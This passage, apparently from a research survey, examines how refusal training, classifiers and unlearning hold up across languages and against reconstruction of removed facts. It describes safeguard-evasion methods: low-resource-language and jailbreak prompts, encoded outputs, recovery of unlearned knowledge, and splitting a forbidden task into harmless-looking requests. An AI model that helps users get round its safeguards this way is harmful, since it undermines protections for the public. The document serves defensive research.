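| Llama 3.1 | 32.5% → 48.0% | 5.9% → 6.5% |

The gate improved all three models and slowed them by at most about 2%. The strongest alternative method in the study did not widen the gap between how often the models refused harmful requests and how often they refused harmless ones. Qwen and Gemma improved even without examples in the target language, but Llama got worse without them.

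Many failures remained, and their main cause differed between the two models. In Gemma, 94% of the harmful requests that the model still answered had not triggered the gate. In Qwen, 68% of such requests had triggered it, but the model answered even with v added. Better calibration could therefore fix most of Gemma's remaining failures but not most of Qwen's. The gate also requires access to the model's internal activity, and the researchers did not test it against people trying to get around it.

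### Directions from Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

If refusal depended on one concept shared equally by all languages, a refusal direction calculated in one language should work in the others. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tested this on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model answered 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik.

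Adding the English direction reduced the share of harmful requests answered to 1% in Belarusian, 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Ivanova also calculated a direction in each language and removed it. Since the model already answered most harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik, there was little room for the share to rise, so Ivanova measured the effect as

e = (c_after − c_before) / (1 − c_before),

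where c is the share of harmful requests the model answers. A value of 1 means that every remaining refusal disappeared.

The English direction scored at least 0.8 in all four languages. The Belarusian direction scored 0.93 in English but only 0.13 in Bashkir. The Bashkir direction scored 0.01 in English and below zero in Bashkir itself. Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably affect refusal in any language tested. But in the published figures, removing the Tajik direction raised the share of harmful requests answered from 25% to 72% in Belarusian (e = 0.63) and from 5% to 33% in English.

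These results conflict with the 23-language study less than they seem to. Aziz and colleagues applied a direction from high-resource languages to low-resource ones, and Ivanova's English direction also had a large effect in Bashkir and Tajik. The weak results came from directions calculated in those two languages. In the 23-language study, a direction calculated from a few examples in a low-resource language also usually classified requests less well than a recalibrated high-resource one.

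The two studies are in some tension over how clearly the model separates harmful from harmless requests. Ivanova found that the two barely form separate clusters in Bashkir and Tajik. But clusters can overlap and still differ along one direction, which is all the harmfulness score requires. Ivanova also measured every language at the layer that works best for English, while the Bashkir direction most resembled the English one several layers later. Neither study tested the other's hardest languages with the same method, so the gate might help less in Bashkir than it did in Khmer.

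### Refusal training in one language or twelve

Developers could train a model to refuse in many languages rather than rely on refusals transferring from one language to others. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, compared this with training in English alone. They started with Llama models that others had modified to stop refusing, and trained them to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers after this training in six higher-resource European languages and six lower-resource ones.

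| Training data | Examples | 8B, higher-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, higher-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six higher-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All twelve languages | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |

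In Krasnodębska and colleagues' figures, training on all twelve languages gave the lowest rate of harmful answers in the 70-billion-parameter model. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it gave the highest average rate of the four training options, 3.5%, compared with 2.5% for English alone, although they write that it gave the lowest rate in both models.

With English-only examples, the smaller model often replied in a different language from the question, which complicates its result. The share of replies in the right language fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in the wrong language is still safe, but a user may not understand it. For the larger model, using twelve languages may have worked better partly because it provided twelve times as many examples.

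Further runs trained the smaller model on one language at a time, which gives a fairer view of transfer. Averaged over all twelve test languages, harmful answers were least common after training in English (2.5%) and most common after training in Latvian (20.8%). Similarly, the English direction affected other languages more reliably than the Bashkir one did. Xiang and colleagues found a similar pattern for unlearning, which spread best from languages with a lot of training data.

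In these experiments, English-only training removed most harmful answers in every language, but the larger model still gave harmful answers to 20% of harmful requests in Slovenian. This is compatible with the large gap in the 23-language study because the two studies define "low-resource" differently. Krasnodębska and colleagues put Polish in that group, while Aziz and colleagues count it as high-resource. None of the twelve languages is as scarce online as Amharic or Khmer. The models had also refused requests in many languages before other people disabled their refusals, so the new training may have restored an old ability rather than taught a new one.

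### Models that are less safe in English

Sometimes the gap is reversed, and a model is less safe in English than in other languages. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million answers from commercial models in ten languages. They counted each model separately at each randomness setting, for a total of 61 configurations. In 22 of these, the model gave unsafe answers most often in English. These included all 16 configurations of Grok, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Failure to understand the language explains little of this, as only 2.2% of Grok's answers showed signs of it.

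To separate the possible causes, Zhang and colleagues modeled the probability that model j answers prompt i safely in language L as

P(safe) = σ(α_i[(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)]).

σ turns any number into a probability. θ_j is the general safety of model j, and δ_jL is how much that safety shifts in language L. β_i is the difficulty of prompt i, γ_L is the general difficulty of language L, and τ_iL is the extra difficulty of prompt i in language L. α_i is how sharply prompt i separates safer models from less safe ones.

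Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, though a few bad translations produced extreme values. High values were more common for theft and weapons than for abstract subjects such as discrimination, so some kinds of harm may carry over between languages less well than others. Models that refused one kind of harm generally refused the rest, which is some evidence for a general concept of a harmful request. But this pattern comes from comparing whole models, so it can't show that each model uses a single mechanism.

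The wording of an attack can also affect comparisons between languages. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) translated 1,235 requests about weapons, violence, crime and sensitive information from English into Korean. Models' responses were less harmful in Korean. But when they removed the jailbreak wording and made the requests directly, this advantage shrank for closed models and reversed for open ones. So some of the apparent safety in Korean came from jailbreak wording that worked better in English.

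There is little evidence on commercial models in the lowest-resource languages. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but only 35–55% in four West African languages, with 14 prompts per language. The English prompts were direct, while the others pursued the same aims through folklore, history or fiction, so language was not the only difference. The scoring also relied on English refusal phrases, so it could have missed a refusal in Yoruba.

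### Classifiers in other languages

A separate classifier can learn misleading features too. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open request classifier based on the approach of Constitutional Classifiers, with training examples in 46 languages. In an early design, its developers translated only the harmful examples. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger, and rated a Chinese sentence about nice weather as almost certainly harmful. To correct this, the developers paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject and translated both.

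The table shows how well this worked for the larger, 4-billion-parameter version. The last column is the percentage of harmful requests flagged minus the percentage of harmless ones flagged, so a perfect classifier would score 100.

| Language group | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged | Difference in flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.3% | 16.1% | 83.6 |
| European and Hebrew | 1.3% | 12.7% | 86.0 |
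| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 1.9% | 17.6% | 80.5 |
| Arabic script | 2.6% | 17.8% | 79.6 |
| Southeast Asian | 12.0% | 52.6% | 35.4 |
| Indic | 9.3% | 60.7% | 30.0 |

The classifier caught about 90% of harmful requests in the last two groups, but mainly because it flagged more than half of all requests. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes false alarms as far more common in every other group than in English, because its text uses an English rate of 2.4%. The table gives the English rate as 16.1%, and only the Southeast Asian and Indic groups have clearly higher rates than that.

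Each of those two groups probably represents a single language. The developers report an overall false-alarm rate of 19.2%, and the group figures average to exactly that if each group is weighted by its number of languages in PolyGuardPrompts, a 17-language test from another team. This suggests the figures come from that test, where Hindi is the only Indic language and Thai the only Southeast Asian one. The test includes no African languages, although the classifier was trained on seven.

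*UbuntuGuard* (2026), an independent benchmark for African languages, found that every family of classifiers it tested scored highest in English. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model, which reads a written policy along with the text, scored 97.3 out of 100 in English on a measure that combines misses and false alarms. A classifier that applies a policy well in English may therefore apply it less well in other languages.

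A probe that reads the main model's activity might transfer more easily. With the same examples, the gate's classifier did about as well as a larger safety classifier, or better. But a probe with one cutoff for all languages could miss harmful requests that score lower in Khmer or Amharic. Developers would need to calibrate it in each language, or at least in a related one, and they would also need sound examples. HaloGuard's developers had a language model check whether translations preserved the harmful intent of the originals. In an Amharic trial, it rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review found accurate, so they switched the check off for that language.

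## Can the target be rebuilt from parts that were left alone?

Rewording and translation change how a user asks for the target. A user can also reach the target without asking for it, through facts that nobody removed or answers that no policy forbids.

Suppose a team has removed from a model the fact that Q is made from A and B. The model still contains the fact that Q is the product of the Hansen reaction, and it learned from a chapter on dyes that the Hansen reaction combines A with B. If the model can combine these two facts, it can reconstruct the recipe. A user can also reconstruct it by asking for each fact separately.

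In general, if facts F and G together imply fact H, removing H alone fails in a model that knows F and G and can reason. Developers have three ways out:

- *Remove F or G as well.* This breaks the inference, but it costs a fact the developers wanted to keep. The Hansen reaction may also make a hundred useful dyes. If F follows from still other facts, some of those have to go too.
- *Take away the model's ability to draw inferences.* This would cost most of what people use the model for.
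- *Block only the step from F and G to H.* This looks cheapest, but training tends to find simple patterns, and a rule with one exception is more complicated than the rule alone. The likely result is either a block that fails under a new kind of question or wider damage to the model's reasoning.

Only the first option also stops a person from getting F and G from the model and drawing the conclusion themselves. Even then, a user who already knows the missing fact can put it in the prompt, as they can with models trained on filtered data.

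Some targets are easier to rebuild than others. A stranger's phone number can be inferred from almost nothing else, so a team may be able to remove it without removing other facts. A chemical recipe is connected to a lot of other chemistry, which a model may be able to use to rebuild it. Rebuilding also gets easier as models get better at combining facts.

### One fact in an invented family

A small example shows how quickly the removals add up. Suppose a model knows eight facts:

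1. Nora's child is Ida.
2. Ida's mother is Nora.
3. Ida's father is Tom.
4. Nora's husband is Tom.
5. Tom's wife is Nora.
6. Ida's brother is Leo.
7. Leo's mother is Nora.
8. Tom is a baker.

Suppose also that the model, or its user, can apply four rules:

- If Y's mother is X, then X's child is Y.
- If X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then X's child is Y.
- If Y's brother is Z and Z's mother is X, then X's child is Y.
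- If Y's father is Z and Z's wife is X, then Y's mother is X.

Nora asks the company to remove fact 1. If the company removes only that fact, fact 2 still implies it. If the company also removes fact 2, facts 3 and 4 still imply fact 1, because Nora's husband is Ida's father. Facts 6 and 7 also imply fact 1, through Leo. Facts 3 and 5 imply fact 2, which in turn implies fact 1.

To close every route, the company has to remove facts 1 and 2 and at least one fact from each of the pairs 3 and 4, 3 and 5, and 6 and 7. Removing fact 3 breaks two of the pairs, so the smallest sufficient set has four facts: 1, 2, 3 and either 6 or 7. If the company wants to keep fact 3, that Tom is Ida's father, it has to remove both facts about the marriage, 4 and 5, for a total of five. Hiding one fact therefore requires removing at least half of the facts the model had learned about the family.

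### Deep unlearning

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a definition. Let K be the facts a model knows, R the rules, and U the facts that an algorithm removes when told to remove a target fact k. Let Ω(K∖U, R) be the remaining facts together with everything the rules imply from them. The algorithm deeply unlearns k if

k ∉ Ω(K∖U, R).

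A set of removals is minimal if it achieves this and no smaller part of it would. Minimal sets can differ in size. The family has four minimal sets: {1, 2, 3, 6}, {1, 2, 3, 7}, {1, 2, 4, 5, 6} and {1, 2, 4, 5, 7}.

Wu and colleagues score an algorithm against whichever minimal set U\* it comes closest to completing:

recall = |U ∩ U\*| / |U\*|, and accuracy = |(K∖U\*)∖U| / |K∖U\*|.

Recall is the share of the necessary removals that the algorithm made. Accuracy is the share of all other facts that it left in place. If an algorithm removed facts 1, 2 and 8 from the family, it would make two of the four removals in {1, 2, 3, 6}, for a recall of 0.5. It would also remove one of the four facts outside that set (fact 8, Tom's job), for an accuracy of 0.75. The target could still be deduced, as it can whenever recall is below 1, because any set of removals that prevents every deduction of the target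 contains a minimal set.

Wu and colleagues tested four algorithms on 400 facts about the family relationships of 100 invented people, 300 facts about their birth years, birthplaces and jobs, and 48 rules. They taught the facts to four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, then removed each of 55 family facts separately. Gradient ascent could remove the target fact while losing little else, but no algorithm averaged 0.8 on both recall and accuracy in deep unlearning. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 came closest, with an average accuracy of 0.77 when recall reached 0.8. Deeply unlearning a single fact could require removing more than ten.

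The models mostly lost facts closely related to the target. When gradient ascent reached a recall of 0.8, the two Llama models kept more than 80% of the facts about birthplaces, birth years and jobs, but only about 60% of those about family relationships.

These results are from 2024, and the models were small. Most of the algorithms did better on the larger ones, and Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models better capture how facts are connected, so unlearning one fact also weakens related facts. The same connections might help a model deduce the fact again.

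### Questions that pass through a removed fact

In deep unlearning, the removed fact is a conclusion the model must no longer be able to reach. A removed fact can also be a step toward another answer. For example, a model that has lost the fact that Nora's child is Ida should not be able to answer "Where does Nora's child go to school?" Questions that require joining two or more facts are called multi-hop questions.

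Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Chains*, tried to remove single facts from Llama 3.1 8B and then asked multi-hop questions that depended on them. After unlearning with NPO and a retain set, they could still extract the answers to 90.0% of the multi-hop questions, down from 98.1%. For direct questions, the figure fell from 99.2% to 66.8%. Removal was far from complete even there, so the extra reasoning step explains only part of the failure.

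Their remedy splits a multi-hop question into direct ones, has the original model answer them, and checks how uncertain the altered model is about each answer. If the uncertainty is high for any answer, the system replies "I don't know". This is suppression, since the system keeps a complete copy of the original model.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, extended the test to six kinds of reasoning, including following a chain of facts, using another name for the subject, and eliminating the alternatives. They applied six unlearning algorithms to three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and measured forgetting as

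1 − (accuracy after unlearning) / (accuracy before).

When they simply asked the questions, the results were mixed. Unlearning had worked less well on a given kind of multi-hop question than on the direct questions in 62 of the 108 comparisons their figures allow. The kind of reasoning made a large difference. One algorithm cut Llama's accuracy by 63.5% on chains of facts, but by only 27.6% on questions that required reasoning backward from a false consequence. Some algorithms even made a model more accurate on certain kinds of multi-hop question.

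The pattern was clearer when the researchers tried to recover the knowledge. On questions that the models failed after unlearning, they tested three recovery methods, none of which gives a model new information. In 40 of 54 comparisons, the methods recovered a larger share of the multi-hop answers than of the direct ones, by a median of about 6 percentage points. Qian and colleagues conclude that the unlearning algorithms mainly suppress direct recall and leave the surrounding knowledge in place.

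That conclusion fits the deep unlearning results, but guessing may account for some of the gap. In one example, the removed fact is that a man was a citizen of France, and the multi-hop question asks for the continent. There are far fewer continents than countries, so a model that had lost the fact could still often guess the continent correctly. Measuring how often would require a reference model retrained without the fact.

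### NEDS: removing a fact while holding its neighbors still

The unlearning data in the *GONE* benchmark contains only direct questions about the target. Evaluators then ask paraphrased, reversed and multi-hop questions. They also ask about other facts with the same subject, chosen so that no short chain of facts links their answers to the removed one.

*GONE* also introduces an algorithm called NEDS, which applies NPO to the target while training the model to keep giving the right answers about ten closely related facts. The table compares NEDS with NPO alone. In the first three columns, 1 means the model's answers share no words with the right answers. In the last column, 1 means its answers contain all the words in the right answers.

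| Model | Method | Direct | Reversed | Multi-hop | Other facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3 8B | NPO | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3 8B | NEDS | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | NPO | 0.99 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Mistral 7B | NEDS | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

On Llama, NPO removed much of the direct answer but left most of the reversed one, and NEDS did far better on both. The Mistral results are less impressive. The unaltered model already missed many of the multi-hop questions, and NPO alone did as well as NEDS on those questions and better on the reversed ones. A score of 1.00 may also be higher than the retrained reference's.

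NEDS deliberately protects the facts closest to the target, which may include facts that imply it. In the family example, it might stop a model from naming Nora's child while ensuring it still names Ida's mother. The multi-hop score measures whether the model combines the remaining facts, but a person may still be able to ask for them one at a time and combine them.

### Searching for supporting facts and cutting them

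DUMIC, a method that Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, takes the opposite approach and removes some of the neighbors on purpose. It does not need a list of rules:

1. Starting from the target's subject, it asks the model for related facts and follows them from one name to the next until it reaches the target's object. It also decodes the model's internal activity to find relevant names that the answers leave out.
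2. A language model checks whether each chain of facts really supports the target. The method discards chains that don't, along with chains containing a fact that the model to be altered does not know.
3. It chooses a set of facts, C, that includes at least one fact from every remaining chain and has the lowest total cost, Σ u(t). Here u(t) is the model's confidence in fact t.
4. An ordinary unlearning algorithm removes these facts and the target.

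The set of facts with the lowest total confidence is not always the smallest. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 in the fact that Ida's father is Tom, and 0.3 and 0.4 in the two facts about the marriage. DUMIC would remove both marriage facts, whose confidences add up to 0.7, and keep the fact about Ida's father. But confidence is only a stand-in for usefulness. For Q, the link with the lowest confidence might be an obscure reaction that a few chemists depend on.

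Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC on relationships in the Harry Potter novels, using the 100 facts with the most supporting chains. They scored each chain from 0 (as strong as before) to 1 (broken, meaning the model got at least one fact in it wrong). The table gives the results for NPO with a retain set. The last column shows how often the model's answers about nearby facts stayed the same.

| Model | Facts removed | Average chain score | Nearby answers unchanged |
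|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | Target only | 0.555 | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Target and cheapest cut | 0.883 | 89.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Target and all supporting facts | 0.947 | 61.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Target only | 0.387 | 92.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Target and cheapest cut | 0.583 | 84.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Target and all supporting facts | 0.999 | 19.6% |

On Qwen, the cut gives most of the benefit of removing every supporting fact, with much smaller drawbacks. On Gemma, it leaves much of the chains' strength intact. Gradient ascent on all the supporting facts broke the Gemma model, which then failed every question on a reasoning test.

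An average score can overstate how well deduction is blocked, because one intact chain is enough to deduce the target. On Qwen, each target had about 32 chains, and the best score with a cut was 0.936. If the remaining 6.4% consisted of whole chains, about two per target would have survived.

The search also misses chains. On Gemma, it found 1,376 valid ones, whereas a search through a network of facts built from the novels found 2,794. DUMIC also became less effective as the list of targets grew. On Qwen, the average score across five algorithms fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. Wang and colleagues suggest the search may have covered less of the support for the added targets. A body of hazardous chemistry would contain many more than 200 facts.

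### Edits that should spread

Deep unlearning traces a fact back to whatever implies it. Knowledge editing works in the other direction, because an edit should also update whatever the new fact implies. If an edit changes the model's answer about who is president of a country, the model should also change its answer about the president's spouse.

Cohen and colleagues introduced the benchmark RippleEdits in 2024 to measure this. The table illustrates its six tests with an example edit that changes Ida's mother from Nora to Vera. The fifth test uses a separate edit that gives Ida a second brother.

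| Test | Question after the edit | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Vera's child? | Ida |
| Compositionality I | What is the job of Ida's mother? | Vera's job |
| Compositionality II | Who is the mother of Leo's sister? | Vera |
| Subject aliasing | Who is the mother of Ida, called by her nickname? | Vera |
| Forgetfulness | Is Leo still Ida's brother? | Yes |
| Relation specificity | Where was Ida born? | The same place as before |

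The first four tests check whether the edit spreads, and the other two check whether it damages facts that should stay the same. Researchers often combine the two compositionality tests into one reasoning score.

MQuAKE, an older benchmark, focuses on chains of facts. Each item contains one or more edits, the chain before and after them, and a multi-hop question whose answer changes as a result. Some edits introduce invented facts, and others replace outdated ones. Choi's group and Qian's group adapted MQuAKE for unlearning.

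*ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) showed that editing one fact does little to update the facts that follow from it. MEMIT wrote the requested fact into Llama 3 8B 99.8% of the time, but the model answered only 18.6% of the logical generalization questions correctly. The paper's method finds rules in a public database of facts and prompts the model to select those that hold generally. It then uses these rules to work out what follows from an edit, and writes those consequences into the model along with the edit. This raised logical generalization to 58.7%, though the share of successful edits fell to 90.0%.

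Rules cannot always determine what should change. If an editor makes Alice and Carol sisters, they should presumably have the same father, but either one may have joined the other's family. Dong and colleagues keep both options in the rule and let the user or another part of the system choose.

Another criticism of RippleEdits is that it takes the intermediate facts in its questions from an outside database. If the model has learned that a university is in a different city from the one the database lists, it can reason correctly from an edit and still be marked wrong. Low scores may therefore partly reflect differences between the model and the database on facts that weren't edited.

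*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent results. Its method, JNO, plans the changes to an edited fact and its consequences together, and limits changes that would disturb nearby facts. JNO declines about 4% of edits as too risky, but the scores still include those requests. The table also includes *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025), a method that computes an edit using only the parts of the model's activity specific to the edited subject and its new object. All scores are percentages for Llama 3 8B.

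| Method | Edit itself | Logical generalization | Reasoning | Aliasing | Relation specificity | Forgetfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.3 | 53.8 | 37.3 | 58.2 | 36.1 | 36.1 |
| MEMIT | 95.2 | 58.3 | 38.9 | 61.1 | 43.5 | 37.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.2 | 60.5 | 43.2 | 62.6 | 55.7 | 41.4 |
| SUIT | 98.7 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 68.5 | 58.2 | 47.6 |
| JNO | 96.2 | 72.1 | 58.2 | 73.3 | 72.4 | 63.8 |

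JNO has the best score on every test except the edit itself. But Huang and colleagues also gave every method the related facts to write or preserve. This probably explains why MEMIT scores 58.3% for logical generalization here, almost the same as with ChainEdit, compared with 18.6% on its own. Most of the spreading seems to come from writing in the consequences one by one, so it depends on someone having listed them.

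The damage to other facts is just as large a problem. Huang and colleagues averaged the results of five editing methods on GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters. They found that 62.5% of the facts that should have changed with an edit did, but 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. These errors were more common where the facts to preserve had keys close to one another, which suggests that an edit would do more harm in an area where keys are crowded together, such as chemistry.

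Even the best method in the table fails more than a quarter of the logical generalization questions. For Q, such incomplete spreading would mean that the old recipe could still be rebuilt.

### Forbidden tasks in permitted pieces

Refusal training and classifiers face a similar problem when the parts of a task are spread over several requests. A policy may forbid the recipe for Q but permit questions about the properties of A, the properties of B and the Hansen reaction. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) give two arguments that judging outputs one at a time cannot catch everything.

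One argument concerns encoded text and rests on three assumptions. First, a forbidden text is still forbidden when it is encoded, as long as its reader can decode it, because the meaning is the same. Second, the model can encode its answer in any code the user specifies. Third, the filter has no information about which codes the user knows.

Let P be the set of permitted texts up to some maximum length, and suppose it includes a text p but not a text q. Some reversible code turns q into p, and the filter can't distinguish an ordinary p from q encoded for a user who can decode it. By the first assumption, the filter must then forbid p, which contradicts the supposition that p is permitted. P therefore contains every text or none.

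The proof is valid, but it uses a very strict standard that forbids any text that could possibly be a coded message. A real filter can permit an answer that is very unlikely to be one. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that models don't always follow complicated instructions correctly, although tools that run code help them do so.

An exchange classifier, which reads the request as well, might detect the instruction to use a code. But if the instruction amounts to a program, the classifier has to predict what the program will do. Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide such questions for every program. The theorem applies to idealized computers with unlimited memory, so it suggests that the task is hard for real systems but doesn't prove that it is impossible.

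The other argument, about composition, applies even to a filter that only looks for forbidden words. Suppose a forbidden text w consists of parts e₁, …, eₙ arranged in a structure S. If the policy permits each part by itself, and the user knows or can learn S, the user can obtain w without any single answer breaking the rules. This is the inference from F and G to H again, except that the user does the reasoning.

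This argument is harder to dismiss, because many parts of harmful projects also have ordinary uses. Its main limit is its assumption about S. Someone who knows how all the parts fit together has already made some progress toward the goal, so the argument applies less to novices, who may need help mainly with the structure. A policy could forbid the parts too, but that would mean refusing many legitimate requests. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a security problem and rely on measures such as access controls and user monitoring, rather than expect a better classifier to solve it.

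### Defenses that remember earlier requests

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) describes real cases that fit the composition argument. In one, people applied for remote jobs under false identities and used a language model at each stage of recruitment. A request for a cover letter or an interview answer looks the same whether or not the applicant's identity is real, so the fraud was visible only when the requests were viewed together.

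To measure the problem, they needed tasks that guarded models refuse and weak unguarded models can't do. They had a language model write 4,800 candidate questions. They kept a question only if several strong models that rarely refuse agreed on the answer, a model with strong safety training refused it, and weaker models usually got it wrong. Fifty biology questions passed every test, along with some on cybersecurity. The measure of harm is the uplift

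Δ = r_attack − r_weak,

where r_attack is the share of tasks completed with the strong model's help and r_weak is the share that the weak model completes alone.

Splitting a task into separate questions that looked harmless made the most difference for models that reliably refuse direct requests. When Brown and colleagues asked the biology questions directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly, because it refused nearly all the rest. When its help came through the separate questions, the figure was 45–51%, though this includes some lucky guesses because the biology questions were multiple choice. For o3-mini, which answered 78% of the biology questions directly, the separate questions raised the figure only to 81–82%.

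These pieces were much harder than jailbreak prompts to tell apart from ordinary questions, and defenses that judged each request alone struggled with them. In a Llama model's internal activity, most of the pieces lay close to harmless biology questions, while the jailbreak prompts lay close to questions that models refuse.

As an alternative, Brown and colleagues tested defenses that record each account's requests and answers and judge that history as a whole, rather than each request alone. If evidence of misuse builds up, the provider can block that user without affecting others. Brown and colleagues found these defenses promising for detecting tasks that have been split into pieces, but they still judge that attackers have a considerable advantage. The defenses also work only if the provider can tell which requests come from the same person.

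## How much useful ability is lost as the target widens?

If a team can't stop people from getting the recipe for Q through rewording, translation or related facts, it can widen its target by blocking every question about Q or leaving out all the surrounding chemistry. Each step closes more routes to the recipe but also removes more of what people need for other purposes.

Suppose users ask 1,000 questions about Q and related chemistry, and 20 of the answers would help someone make Q. The table uses invented figures.

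| What the team blocks | Dangerous answers blocked (of 20) | Harmless answers lost (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
| One exact sentence | 1 | 0 |
| The fact that Q is made from A and B, in any wording | 9 | 5 |
| Everything about Q | 16 | 90 |
| All chemistry related to Q | 20 | 980 |

The last step blocks 4 more dangerous answers and 890 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Let H be the extra harm from answering a dangerous question, B the benefit of answering a harmless one, and p the probability that a question is dangerous. Blocking is the better choice if

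pH > (1 − p)B, or equivalently p > B / (B + H).

For the questions added in the last step, p is 4/894, or about 0.45%. If H is 1,000 times B, the threshold is about 0.1%, so the team should block the whole field. If H is 100 times B, the threshold is about 1%, so the team should not block it.

The team could avoid this choice if it found a boundary that separated the 4 dangerous answers from the 890 harmless ones. Much of the disagreement over wide targets is about whether such boundaries exist.

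### The dual-use argument

The pessimistic view is that, for the abilities that matter most, the useful ability can't be separated from the harmful one. A programmer who writes secure code has to know how attackers exploit insecure code. Understanding what a malicious input could do shows the programmer why a program should check its input, but it also helps them break into a program that doesn't. A doctor who treats poisoning has to know which substances poison people, at what dose and how quickly. Even emotional support requires an understanding of people's weak points that a manipulator could use.

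On this view, the same knowledge can often be used for both useful and dangerous purposes. Better labels or a more precise unlearning algorithm would not help, because removing the harmful ability would also remove the useful one.

Anthropic gives two examples from medicine of useful work that resembles dangerous work. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Developing captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, involved isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic adds that sophisticated attackers know how to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research.

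The dangerous detail is often much narrower than the field. A doctor needs to recognize and treat a poisoning, but not to know how to make the poison in quantity or spread it. A programmer needs to find and repair a flaw, which usually doesn't require a finished attack. Safe-completion training relies on this difference when it teaches a model to discuss a subject without operational detail.

This reply works well where a harmful project requires a step that the useful one doesn't. It works less well in research, where the steps may be identical. Someone designing a molecule to act strongly on a human protein does much the same work whether the aim is a medicine or a poison.

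Experiments can test part of this dispute. If a method removes hazardous biology and leaves the rest of biology intact, the two must be separable to that extent. If the method also damages the rest, the result is harder to interpret, because the method may have been too crude to separate them.

### Damage to neighboring subjects

Crude methods cause damage unrelated to dual use. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that unlearning the fact that Paris is the capital of France also unlearned the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly. Knowing the second fact doesn't require knowing the first, so a better method could in principle remove only the first.

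*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations* attributes the damage to how unlearning algorithms compute their updates. Most of the internal activity involved in recalling a fact is general and also helps the model recall other facts of the same kind, so an update based on all of that activity weakens those facts too. Developers usually try to repair the damage by training on a retain set, but the paper proposes filtering out the general part before making the update. It predicts that unlearning biological hazards disrupts many harmless biological concepts in the same way, though the capitals example shows only that the mechanism exists.

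The training examples can cause further damage. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) includes a hazardous-knowledge sample that describes the early spread of COVID-19, with case counts and the groups most at risk. The reasoning used as a training target replaces this epidemiology with general advice and positive aspects of the pandemic response. Doctors and health officials need the kind of information in the original text.

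Methods that switch off features have a similar problem. *CRISP* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders, and its target features include one labeled as vaccines and immunization, one as viral infections and medical testing, and one as economic inequality. Such labels can be wrong, but if these are roughly right, the target includes a good deal of public health and some material that isn't biology.

Evaluations often fail to detect this damage. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) follows a common procedure, measuring forgetting with WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions and lost ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) uses the same tests and reports that its method brings WMDP scores close to chance while preserving MMLU scores better than aggressive unlearning does.

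The MMLU average covers 57 subjects, so it can hide a large loss in one of them. If each subject counts equally, a 40-point fall in virology, one of the 57, lowers the average by only about 0.7 points (40/57). Li and colleagues' early method caused a similar kind of loss in introductory virology.

Two recent studies test for losses closer to the target. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) gives a language model each text from the biology forget set and asks it to write five safe questions about terms in the text, preferably terms on the border between general biology and expert virology. The sample questions include "What is cytomegalovirus (CMV)?" and one about the autoimmune disease lupus. An ordinary model should be able to answer them, so a wrong answer after unlearning would suggest that the method removed too much.

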